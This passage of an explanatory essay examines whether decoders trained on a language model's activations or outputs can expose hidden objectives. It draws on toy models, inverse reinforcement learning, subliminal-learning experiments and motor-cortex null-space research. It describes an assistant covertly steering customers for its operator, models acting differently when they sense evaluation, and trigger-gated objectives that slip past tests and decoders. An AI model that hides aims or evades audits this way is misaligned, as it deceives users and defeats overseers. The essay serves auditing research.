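# What a decoder trained on a model's outputs can and cannot reveal about its hidden objectives

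## Decoders, activations and hidden objectives

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some of its tools are trained models in their own right. A decoder takes in the numbers that another model, the subject model, computes while it processes text, and turns them into something a person can use, such as a prediction of what the subject model will write or an answer to a question about it. Researchers build decoders because a model's text leaves out much of what the model has computed. If a user shows a model a picture, asks whether it contains a blue sphere and demands a one-word reply, that word cannot carry the rest of the scene, as Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do your logits know?*

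Developers' safety teams, outside auditors and regulators would most like such a tool to expose hidden objectives. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour in at least some situations and that the model does not disclose. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. An airline customer who mentions that money is extremely tight asks the airline's chat assistant whether to take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund. The airline has used the system prompt, the standing instructions that customers never see, to tell the assistant to promote the voucher. The assistant cites the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher and does not mention the instruction.

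An auditor who could see that system prompt would not need a decoder. An objective is harder to detect when training has left it in the model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that determine how it computes. Such an objective may not be written down anywhere, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or internal state.

The definition uses "aim" loosely to cover both conditioned reflexes and strategies that work through other people's beliefs, since either can harm the person on the other end. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably executing a learned response, with no plan to make Alice believe anything in particular. However, a decoder's success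 on reflexes is weak evidence that it would also catch a strategy.

### From text to activations to probabilities

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two operations inside each layer. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the list at each token separately. Both add their results to the list that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer $\ell$ is

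$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FeedForward}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list just after the attention block has made its addition.

An activation is the list of numbers, $h_\ell$, that a model computes at one layer for one token. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, so a 100-token message produces 6,400 activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can persist into later ones whether or not later layers use it.

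After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the airline assistant's reply so far is "I'd suggest taking the", and only three next tokens are possible, with scores of 2 for "refund", 1 for "voucher" and 0 for "cash". Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the airline's instruction swaps the top two scores, the model picks "voucher" about two times in three. The instruction appears many tokens earlier and can affect those scores only by changing activations along the way, which is the basic reason to look for objectives in the activations.

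### What a decoder learns, and from what

To train a decoder, researchers run the subject model on many texts, record its activations and pair each recording with a target, the output the decoder should produce. For each recording, the decoder produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the target, and an automatic procedure adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the loss. The subject model does not change during this training. After many rounds, the researchers give the decoder the subject model's activations on new texts and treat the decoder's output as information about the subject model.

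Decoders range in size from small probes to full language models. A probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict a single labelled property, such as whether a film review is positive. A language model used as a decoder is adapted to accept activations alongside ordinary words and to write sentences about them. It can express far more than a probe can, and it also draws on a great deal of its own knowledge.

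The target matters as much as the size. Three kinds of target recur in the literature, and the airline conversation can illustrate each.

A decoder can be trained to predict upcoming text, such as "Given your budget, I'd suggest taking the voucher." The loss is low when the decoder gives the actual words a high probability. This training needs no labels, so any large body of text will do, whether people or the subject model wrote it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mainly used web text and also tried matching the subject model's own output probabilities. Only training on the subject model's output ties the target directly to what that model does. With web text, a decoder that predicts the passage well gets a low loss even where the subject model would have written something else. Under both options, information that does not help predict the words does not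 lower the loss, and simple algebra shows that such a decoder can therefore fail to reveal an objective.

A decoder can be trained to describe an activation in words so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description might read, "A customer short of money asks about a refund, and the assistant is about to recommend the voucher." The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train their tools this way in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. With this method, no human has to know in advance what an activation contains. But the loss rewards any description that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the subject model acts on what is described. As the researchers note, nothing in the loss requires the description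 to be readable or to match the activation in meaning.

*Labelled answers to questions.* The decoder receives an activation and a question, and is trained to give an answer that the researchers already know. For example, the question might be "Is the assistant trying to steer the customer toward one option?" and the answer "Yes." In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?", mixed with exercises in predicting nearby text. This is the most direct way to get the information an overseer wants, but it requires labelled answers. Researchers can label the sentiment of a review, but not the undisclosed aims of a model they are still investigating. The decoder therefore has to apply what it learned from easy questions to a kind of question it could not be trained on.

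### How an objective stays out of sight

An overseer who reads a model's replies may fail to find an objective for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A hidden objective may change outputs only in situations that nobody sampled. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses the term "hidden intentions" for covert agendas in a model's outputs, and notes that these may appear only under particular phrasings, for particular kinds of user, or occasionally. Random tests can easily miss such rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ random test conversations all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million misses it about 90% of the time, yet a billion conversations after release would contain about 100 instances. *Forecasting Rare Language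 Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look safe in a small trial and fail at the scale of deployment.

It is also generous to assume that tests sample a model's uses at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that test suites often cover too few uses, and that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. No number of tests would detect an objective that operates only outside them. This matters to overseers because the decision to release a model depends largely on tests, and because the untested situation may be the one with the most at stake. A decoder could help if the objective leaves some trace in the activations on ordinary inputs, but it may not.

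A hidden objective may instead affect every answer, but too slightly for a reader to notice. For example, a cooking assistant might name one brand of blender when several would do. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this in which a model's own values tilt its estimates and forecasts without disclosure. No single reply can reveal the tilt, since forecasts of 30% and 33% both look reasonable. Detecting it requires collecting many answers to pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that should be irrelevant, then comparing the averages.

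To detect a shift from 50% to 52% in how often an assistant recommends a product, with the usual statistical thresholds, an auditor needs roughly 10,000 replies to each of two versions of a prompt, and must have guessed which detail to vary between them. Across 10 million customers, the same shift would change the advice that 200,000 people receive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives a reason to expect readers to miss this steering. People can learn to scroll past a sponsored search result, but in a chat the same model answers the question, picks the products and chooses the words.

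Finally, the activations may represent an aim that has no effect on behaviour. If a user pastes in a swindler's four-paragraph letter and asks how many paragraphs it has, the activations may well encode what the swindler wants, but the answer is "four" regardless. Strictly, an aim that has no effect in any situation falls outside the definition of a hidden objective. "No effect" here means no change in what the model does, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost always produce at least minutely different output probabilities.

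Overseers have two reasons to care about idle representations. A decoder that picks one up can set off a false alarm, and a developer may then retrain or withhold a harmless model. Further training could also connect an idle representation to behaviour. An idle aim and an aim that affects behaviour only under an untested trigger can look identical in testing, because in both cases the decoder's output mentions an aim and the model's conduct shows no sign of it.

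### Decodable and used

Information in the activations is decodable if some decoder can recover it, and used if it affects what the system does. Researchers show that information is used by changing it and watching the behaviour.

A claim that information can be decoded from a model's activations means little until it specifies which decoder recovered the information and how accurately. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models, the standard design, turn different input texts into different activations, so the exact text is in principle recoverable. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore recover from the activations anything a reader could work out from the text. Researchers like simple probes partly because a linear probe has little capacity to compute the answer itself. But it is risky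 to infer from a probe's failure that the information is absent, because the probe may be too limited to recover it.

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier with recordings of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence of what the activity represents, and argued that it is false. For language models, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but that extractability does not guarantee use.

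Evidence of use comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state. Barez and colleagues describe two common forms. In the first, researchers find a direction $w$ in the activations that carries the property and erase it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

then let the model continue from $\tilde{h}$. If erasing the direction for "promote the voucher" brings back the recommendation of the refund, the model was probably using it. In the second, they copy the relevant part of an activation from a conversation that contains the instruction into one that lacks it, and see whether the voucher appears. Neither form is airtight. The erasure may damage other information that shares the direction, so a change in behaviour can mislead. And if nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or may use it only in situations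 outside the test.

A decoder that seems to have found an objective therefore raises two questions: whether the system uses the recovered information, and whether the decoder read the system at all or learned to do the task itself. A capable decoder can reconstruct the subject model's input text and answer from that, a shortcut known as input recovery. In the airline case, it could recover the line about the voucher from the activations and conclude, as any reader of the system prompt would, that the assistant has something to sell. That answer would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the decoder could find an objective that exists only in the weights, because then there would be no such line to recover.

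## A small worked model of the blind spot

A system small enough to work out by hand shows how a decoder can predict outputs almost perfectly and still miss an objective. The system's state has three bits. Two of them, $u$ and $v$, are independent fair coin flips. The third, $t$, is a trigger that equals 1 with probability $e$. The output $y$ is $u$ when $t=0$ and $v$ when $t=1$.

In the airline example, $u$ could be the advice that suits the customer, $v$ the advice that suits the airline, and $t$ a rare kind of conversation in which the airline's interest takes priority. The state contains all three bits, so any failure of the decoder comes from how researchers built and trained it.

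### Predicting the output

Suppose researchers train a decoder to predict $y$ from the state $s$. The decoder gives each possible output a probability $q(y|s)$, and its loss on an example is $-\log_2 q(y|s)$, measured in bits. Predicting a fair coin flip costs 1 bit. Averaged over many examples, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(y|s)] = H(y|s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,q(\cdot|s))\big].$$

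Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the state is known. The term $D$ penalizes departures from the true probabilities $p$ and is zero only where $q$ equals $p$, so the best decoder reproduces $p$.

If $e=0$, the output equals $u$ whatever $v$ is. A decoder then minimizes its loss only if it makes the same prediction for $v=0$ and $v=1$. More data or a larger decoder would not change this, because the training target does not depend on $v$.

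That may be harmless, since $v$ could be a representation the model doesn't use. But $e$ is the trigger's frequency in the decoder's training data, and the trigger may be more common after release. In that case $v$ is a hidden objective and the decoder has learned to ignore it. The decoder's training loss is zero either way, so an auditor can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

Now let $e=0.001$. A decoder that reads only $u$ is wrong when the trigger fires and $v$ happens to differ from $u$, which has probability $0.001 \times \tfrac12 = 0.0005$. It is right 99.95% of the time, and its average loss is

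$$-0.9995\log_2 0.9995 - 0.0005\log_2 0.0005 \approx 0.006 \text{ bits}.$$

For comparison, the choice among "refund", "voucher" and "cash", with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, has about 1.2 bits of uncertainty that no decoder could remove, which is nearly 200 times as much.

Suppose the decoder has a bottleneck with one slot, which can hold one of the three bits. If the slot holds $v$ or $t$, the output remains almost a coin flip, and the loss is about 1 bit per prediction. If it holds $u$, the loss is 0.006 bits, so training keeps $u$.

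| Bits the decoder reads | Correct predictions | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 99.95% | 0.0062 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 99.95% | 0.0057 |
| $u$ and $t$ | 99.95% | 0.0010 |
| $u$, $v$ and $t$ | 100% | 0 |

Adding $v$ to $u$ saves 0.0005 bits and changes no guesses, because without the trigger $u$ is always the better guess. A second slot would therefore go to $t$. An auditor would then learn that something occasionally makes the output unpredictable, but not what takes over. The objective gets only the third slot. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would see no difference between the first three rows.

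A more flexible bottleneck does not help. If the decoder can compute any single bit from the state and pass that bit on, its best choice is $y$ itself. The loss then falls to zero, and the auditor gets a perfect prediction of the output but no account of either aim behind it.

A decoder with room for all three bits can avoid the blind spot at $e=0.001$. A million training examples include about 1,000 triggered ones, and $u$ and $v$ differ in about 500 of those, which is enough to learn the rule. Researchers could also collect data in which the trigger fires half the time. Reading only $u$ would then add 0.81 bits to the loss, so training would strongly favor a decoder that also reads $v$. But researchers would need to know the trigger already to collect such data.

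Interventions have the same problem, because flipping $v$ changes the output only when the trigger is on. A researcher who flips $v$ in 1,000 randomly chosen states has a 37% chance of seeing no change, and might conclude that the system does not use $v$.

### Rebuilding the state

Suppose researchers instead train the decoder to rebuild the state. Leave $t$ aside, write each bit as $-1$ or $+1$, and let the state be the pair $(u, kv)$, where $k$ is the scale at which the system writes $v$. The variance of the first number is 1 and that of the second is $k^2$. A decoder that keeps only $u$ can do no better for the second number than guess its average, zero. The share of the total variance it loses is

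$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

If the system writes $v$ as strongly as $u$, then $k=1$ and dropping $v$ loses half the variance, even if $v$ has never affected an output. This target can therefore reveal an objective whose trigger never fired in the training data, which predicting outputs could not do.

If the system writes $v$ at a tenth of the scale of $u$, dropping $v$ loses only about 1% of the variance. A researcher who sees a decoder recover the other 99% may well be satisfied with it. At $k=2$, a one-slot decoder keeps $v$ and drops $u$, because dropping $u$ loses only 20% of the variance and dropping $v$ loses 80%. The decoder would then describe an aim that matters in one of every thousand outputs and omit the bit that determines nearly all the others.

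The strength of a signal in the activations is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Even a faint $v$ can completely determine the output whenever the trigger is on, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight. In a real model, even a full-strength $v$ may account for little of the variance, because the activations carry much more information. If the variance of a Llama-3.1-8B activation were spread evenly over its 4,096 directions and $v$ occupied one of them, dropping $v$ would lose only about 0.02% of the variance.

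The opposite case, strong activity that doesn't affect behaviour, occurs in the brain's motor cortex, where some activity never reaches the muscles. How much the choice of target matters for language models is an empirical question, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues are relevant to it.

Training a decoder on labelled answers, here the correct value of $v$, avoids both problems. The decoder will recover $v$ at any $e$ and, without noise, at any scale. But researchers have to think of asking about $v$, and the decoder would score equally well if the model did not use $v$.

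### One behaviour, several objectives

Even a decoder that predicts every output, including the triggered ones, may not reveal which objective the model has. In this example, $u$ and $v$ get their meanings from the story about customers and airlines. The arithmetic would be the same if $v$ stood for the advice that earns the assistant a good rating, as long as that advice always matched the airline's interest.

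Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this ambiguity for decades. They observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer the reward function it is maximising, which is the rule that assigns points to what happens. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, and calls the size of that set "degeneracy". One member of the set awards zero points for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggest preferring rewards that separate the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the preference comes from the researcher, not the data. More data would not remove the need for it, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability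 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the evidence exactly as it was. One of them, potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi$ to each situation and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{current situation})$$

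to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards that come one step later. Over a whole sequence of steps the additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting point.

Suppose a sales assistant earns 10 points for a sale and nothing for anything else, with $\gamma=0.9$. Selling at once is worth 10 points. Explaining the terms first and selling on the next step is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the assistant sells at once. Now let $\Phi$ be 5 once the customer has heard the terms, and 0 otherwise. Explaining the terms now earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ points, and the sale that follows earns $10 - 5 = 5$. The total is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, and selling at once is worth 10, so neither value has changed. The assistant still sells at once without explaining the terms, and a report that it earns points for informing customers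 would be consistent with everything it does.

The ambiguity in that example is fairly harmless, because the two reward functions agree about every course of action. It is more serious when circumstances change. Suppose that recommending the voucher leads to a contented customer half the time and to a complaint half the time. An assistant that receives 5 points for either result averages 5. So does one that receives 100 for a complaint and minus 90 for a contented customer. While the odds stay even, behaviour doesn't reveal whether an assistant is indifferent to complaints or seeks them. If complaints become 90% likely, the averages are 5 and 81, and the two assistants may behave differently.

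Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. Wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward function that fits the old evidence perfectly can give that action any average value. This assumes that the reward can depend on the action's outcome, as in the example. They also show that when the evidence comes from watching an optimal agent, the reward is almost unconstrained in situations the agent never enters, such as those that would trigger a hidden objective but were never tested.

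This ambiguity matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model would do under other conditions, but any reward function that fits is enough to predict or copy behaviour under the same conditions. Evidence from several environments can narrow the range of reward functions that fit, and so can combining kinds of evidence that are ambiguous in different ways.

These theorems need care when applied to language models, because they concern agents in finite environments that maximise a reward, perfectly or with a known kind of error, and a language model may have nothing that could be called a reward function. A decoder also has more information than an observer of behaviour, because it takes in activations, which may differ between two models that act alike. But its training target is still ambiguous, because if two descriptions of an objective predict the same outputs, a loss based on outputs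 does not favour the true one.

### Traces that readers miss

The toy system's outputs are unrealistically clean, since it outputs only $u$ when the trigger is off. A language model's token probabilities carry far more detail, and training that installs an objective changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The objective might therefore leave traces in unrelated text. If so, a decoder trained on outputs would have more to learn from than the calculation above allows.

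Good evidence for such traces comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, say, wolves. The researchers ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these replies, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. In their best run with the model's default prompt, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

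*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) included a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no assigned preference. When asked about politicians, the control student of one model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher was prompted to prefer Trump. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, even though a student trained on such numbers picked up the preference for pandas. Training on a model's outputs can therefore change the behaviour of a copy of that model even when a tool that looks for the trait in those outputs detects almost nothing.

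### The role of a shared starting point

The teacher and student in these experiments start from the same weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original work a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theorem. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

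A one-step version shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L$ the loss on the teacher's hidden task. The teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $\eta_T$ sets the step's size. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on some unrelated inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then shift by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that takes one step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs moves by

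$$\Delta_S = \eta_S\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\eta_S$ is the student's step size. The effect of that step on the student's hidden-task loss is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta_S}{\eta_T}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student either improves at the hidden task or stays the same, even though it has never seen an example of that task. The argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, because it uses the same $J$ and the same gradient for both. With different starting weights, the student could get better or worse at the hidden task.

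*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student is trained to match only some spare outputs of the teacher on random noise, yet it learns to classify digits well above chance. The paper also extends the analysis to many training steps, where the exact guarantee no longer holds but a component that favours alignment remains.

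If $J\Delta_T$ is zero, as in the toy system at $e=0$, the teacher's change does not affect the outputs in question and the student learns nothing. Subliminal learning therefore does not refute the blind-spot argument, but it makes the condition for a complete blind spot much harder to meet. The objective must leave no trace in the output probabilities, not just no trace that a reader can see.

How much of a teacher's hidden behaviour a student picks up depends on the network and on which outputs the student sees. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student learned only from the teacher's scores for digits. A narrow network of a simple type passed on about 41% of the confusion, with large error bars, and wider versions passed on less. Two small convolutional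 networks, a standard design for images, passed on practically none. Simulated quantum circuits passed on about 95%.

### What the 2026 studies dispute

Later experiments show that transfer can occur without a shared start, though it was usually weak in the design Tang and colleagues used. They studied families of small models that differ in known ways. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and training data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

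When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote, same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage. Some of that transfer occurred because the students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In one test between models of different sizes, almost nothing transferred once the researchers removed those names from the loss. An auditor with access to the teacher's probabilities could inspect those for animal names directly.

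Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to the weights, and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. Still, the fragility seems well supported. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost no effect. In the wolf experiment, students trained under the default system prompt and then questioned without one mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of replies, so an auditor who used the wrong prompt would have found little.

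*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. Training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector's direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector affects both which animal the model names and which numbers it writes, and its effect on the numbers is specific to that model. That would explain why a copy of the model can pick up the preference from the numbers while a different model usually picks up little.

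Dubiński and colleagues studied a behaviour that depends on a trigger, which is closer to a hidden objective than a preference for animals is. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teacher's outputs with the trigger off therefore carried part of the rule it follows when the trigger is on. The toy system excludes this by construction, so its numbers probably overstate the blind spot for objectives that training has installed in the weights.

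The same work shows how much the choice of training target matters. In another experiment, the hidden skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network. Students trained to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each step, on unrelated text, explained 38% of the variance in that task, compared with 92% for the teacher. Students trained on the words the teacher actually wrote explained none of it.

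### Decoders copied from the subject model

None of these experiments trained a decoder on activations, so any conclusion about decoders is an inference. It applies to decoders that start as copies of the subject model or of the earlier model it was trained from.

Suppose the decoder starts as a copy of the earlier model, which lacks the objective, and researchers train it to match the subject model's outputs. This is a teacher-student setup with activations as an extra input. The decoder may learn some of the objective from text in which no reader could find it. But it may learn less of it than an ordinary student would, since it can lower its loss by using the activations instead of changing its own default behavior. If researchers copy the subject model itself, the decoder starts with the objective in its weights.

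In both cases, the decoder could have the objective without reporting it. A decoder that has inherited an objective may also have inherited the tendency not to report it. If it does name the objective, the answer may come from its own weights rather than from the activations that researchers gave it. The answer would then be correct about this subject model, but for a reason that would not carry over to the next one.

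Researchers can check for this by giving the decoder activations from a model known to lack the objective. If the decoder still reports the objective, the report does not come from the activations. Training the decoder on text that the subject model did not write would block the subliminal route, at least when the decoder is a copy of the earlier model, but it would also remove the traces that made the subject model's own outputs informative.

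## Brain activity that never reaches the muscles

When a monkey has seen a target but must wait for a signal before reaching for it, neurons in its motor cortex change their firing rates depending on where the target is. Motor cortex connects to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles, so it is not obvious why the arm stays still during this activity.

In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed that preparatory activity in motor cortex can be strong without setting off the muscles, because its effects on them cancel out. The standard explanation used to be that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to set them off. If the proposal is right, motor cortex is a physical case of the problem in the toy system, because it contains a signal that a decoder trained on current output has no reason to learn.

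### How activity can cancel

Suppose a muscle's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of two neurons,

$$m = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are changes from each neuron's resting rate and can therefore be negative. Let both weights be 1. The pattern (3, 3) then gives the muscle an input of 6. The pattern (3, −3) gives it zero, although each neuron has changed its rate by just as much.

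The direction (1, 1) is output-potent, meaning that activity along it affects the muscle, while (1, −1) is output-null, meaning that activity along it does not. Any activity pattern is the sum of a part along each direction. For example, (5, 1) is (3, 3) plus (2, −2), and the muscle responds only to the (3, 3).

With many neurons and muscles, the weights form a matrix $W$, and a pattern $z$ is output-null if $Wz=0$. A hundred neurons that drive ten muscles have at least 90 independent null dimensions, so even random activity would be mostly null. The question is therefore whether preparatory activity lies in the null dimensions more than chance would predict.

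A decoder fitted to muscle activity is blind to null patterns by construction. Adding $z$ to any state $n$ gives

$$W(n+z) = Wn + Wz = Wn,$$

so the two states come with the same training target. As with $v$ in the toy system when the trigger never fires, the decoder has no reason to tell them apart.

### The delayed reach

Kaufman and colleagues recorded neural activity in monkeys' primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex. The monkeys reached from a central point to targets along straight or curved paths. On each trial the target appeared first, and the monkey had to keep its hand and eyes still until a go signal.

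*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary that takes its title from the original paper, describes the analysis. The researchers summarised the neural recordings as a few principal components, patterns of joint activity that capture most of the variation. They used regression to find the weights that best predicted muscle activity from these components during the reach. When they applied the same weights to the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was very small. They then divided the waiting-period activity into its null and potent parts and found most of the variance in the null part. They also ran the analysis with primary motor cortex, instead of the muscles, as the output of premotor cortex.

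Summarising the data this way makes the comparison fairer. If six neural components drive three independent patterns of muscle activity, there are three null and three potent dimensions, so chance alone would split the activity about evenly. The result also counts against at least the simplest form of the older explanation. A scaled-down copy of movement activity, such as (1, 1) instead of (3, 3), would keep the same proportions of null and potent activity, so it would reduce the muscle's input without cancelling it.

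### Silent now and silent always

The null activity in motor cortex appears to have a function. Churchland (2024), in *Motor Networks*, compares it to an object's initial position and velocity, which determine where the object goes next. On this account, preparation puts the network into a particular state, a trigger changes how the network behaves, and the movement unfolds from that state.

In the two-neuron example, suppose that after the go signal the network turns each state $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The prepared state (3, −3) becomes (3, 3), and the muscle's input rises from 0 to 6. The opposite preparation, (−3, 3), becomes (−3, −3), and the input falls from 0 to −6. The muscle shows no difference between the two preparations during the wait, but they lead to opposite movements.

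Suppose the network instead halves its state at every step. The state (3, −3) becomes (1.5, −1.5), then (0.75, −0.75), and the muscle's input stays at zero as the activity dies away. Someone who recorded only the muscle during the wait could not tell this network from the other one.

If the matrix $A$ describes one step of the network, a state $n$ is silent now when $Wn=0$. It is silent always when

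$$WA^k n = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Control engineers call such a state unobservable, because no record of the output, however long, would reveal it.

The difference seems to affect whether preparing is worthwhile. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (2024), Schimel, Kao and Hennequin simulated a motor cortex controlling reaches to one of eight targets, which could receive instructions at any time before or during the reach. They penalised late, premature and inaccurate movements, as well as large instructions. The solution with the lowest penalty was to send instructions early, into null dimensions. But a two-dimensional version whose null activity simply decayed did not prepare at all.

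A decoder can detect activity that does not currently affect the muscle if researchers train it to predict the muscle's later input. Suppose they pair each waiting-period state with the muscle's input one step after the go signal. In the network that rotates its state, the best decoder has weights (1, −1) and correctly predicts 6 and −6. In the network that halves its state, the best prediction is always zero. This is one reason to train a language-model decoder on upcoming text, as Huang and colleagues did.

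Whether activity is always silent depends on which events can occur, because $A$ may change. *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement* (2022) traced such a change in animals that planned a lick to one side and waited for a sound before making it. Neurons in the midbrain responded to the sound, and their signal travelled through the thalamus to motor cortex, where it rapidly replaced planning activity with a motor command. In recordings without the sound, every plan would appear to be permanently silent.

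### Reading plans that monkeys dropped

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, built a decoder to predict upcoming reaches. Two monkeys saw two targets behind virtual barriers. On some trials the barriers blocked one target, which forced the choice, and on others the monkey could reach either. The researchers trained the decoder, a weighted sum of neural activity, on activity before the movement in forced trials, labeled with the side the monkey then reached to. On held-out forced trials, it identified the side 200 milliseconds before the movement with 99% accuracy for one monkey and 94% for the other. On free choices, in the larger datasets, its accuracy was 96% and 88%.

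On some free trials, the decoder's output favoured one target and then switched to the other before the arm had moved. The researchers interpreted these switches as changes of mind. No reach confirmed the earlier plan, so they needed other evidence that the decoder was right. In one test, they blocked a randomly chosen target during the wait. The decoder's output then switched to the other target on about half the trials, as expected if the monkeys had been planning to reach for the blocked target half the time. In another, they blocked a target around the time of the go signal. If the decoder had indicated the blocked target, the monkeys should have needed extra time to plan again. One monkey started a median of 68 milliseconds later in such cases. The other was 24 milliseconds slower, which was not statistically significant.

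I take the dropped plans to be the most useful part of this work for thinking about hidden objectives.

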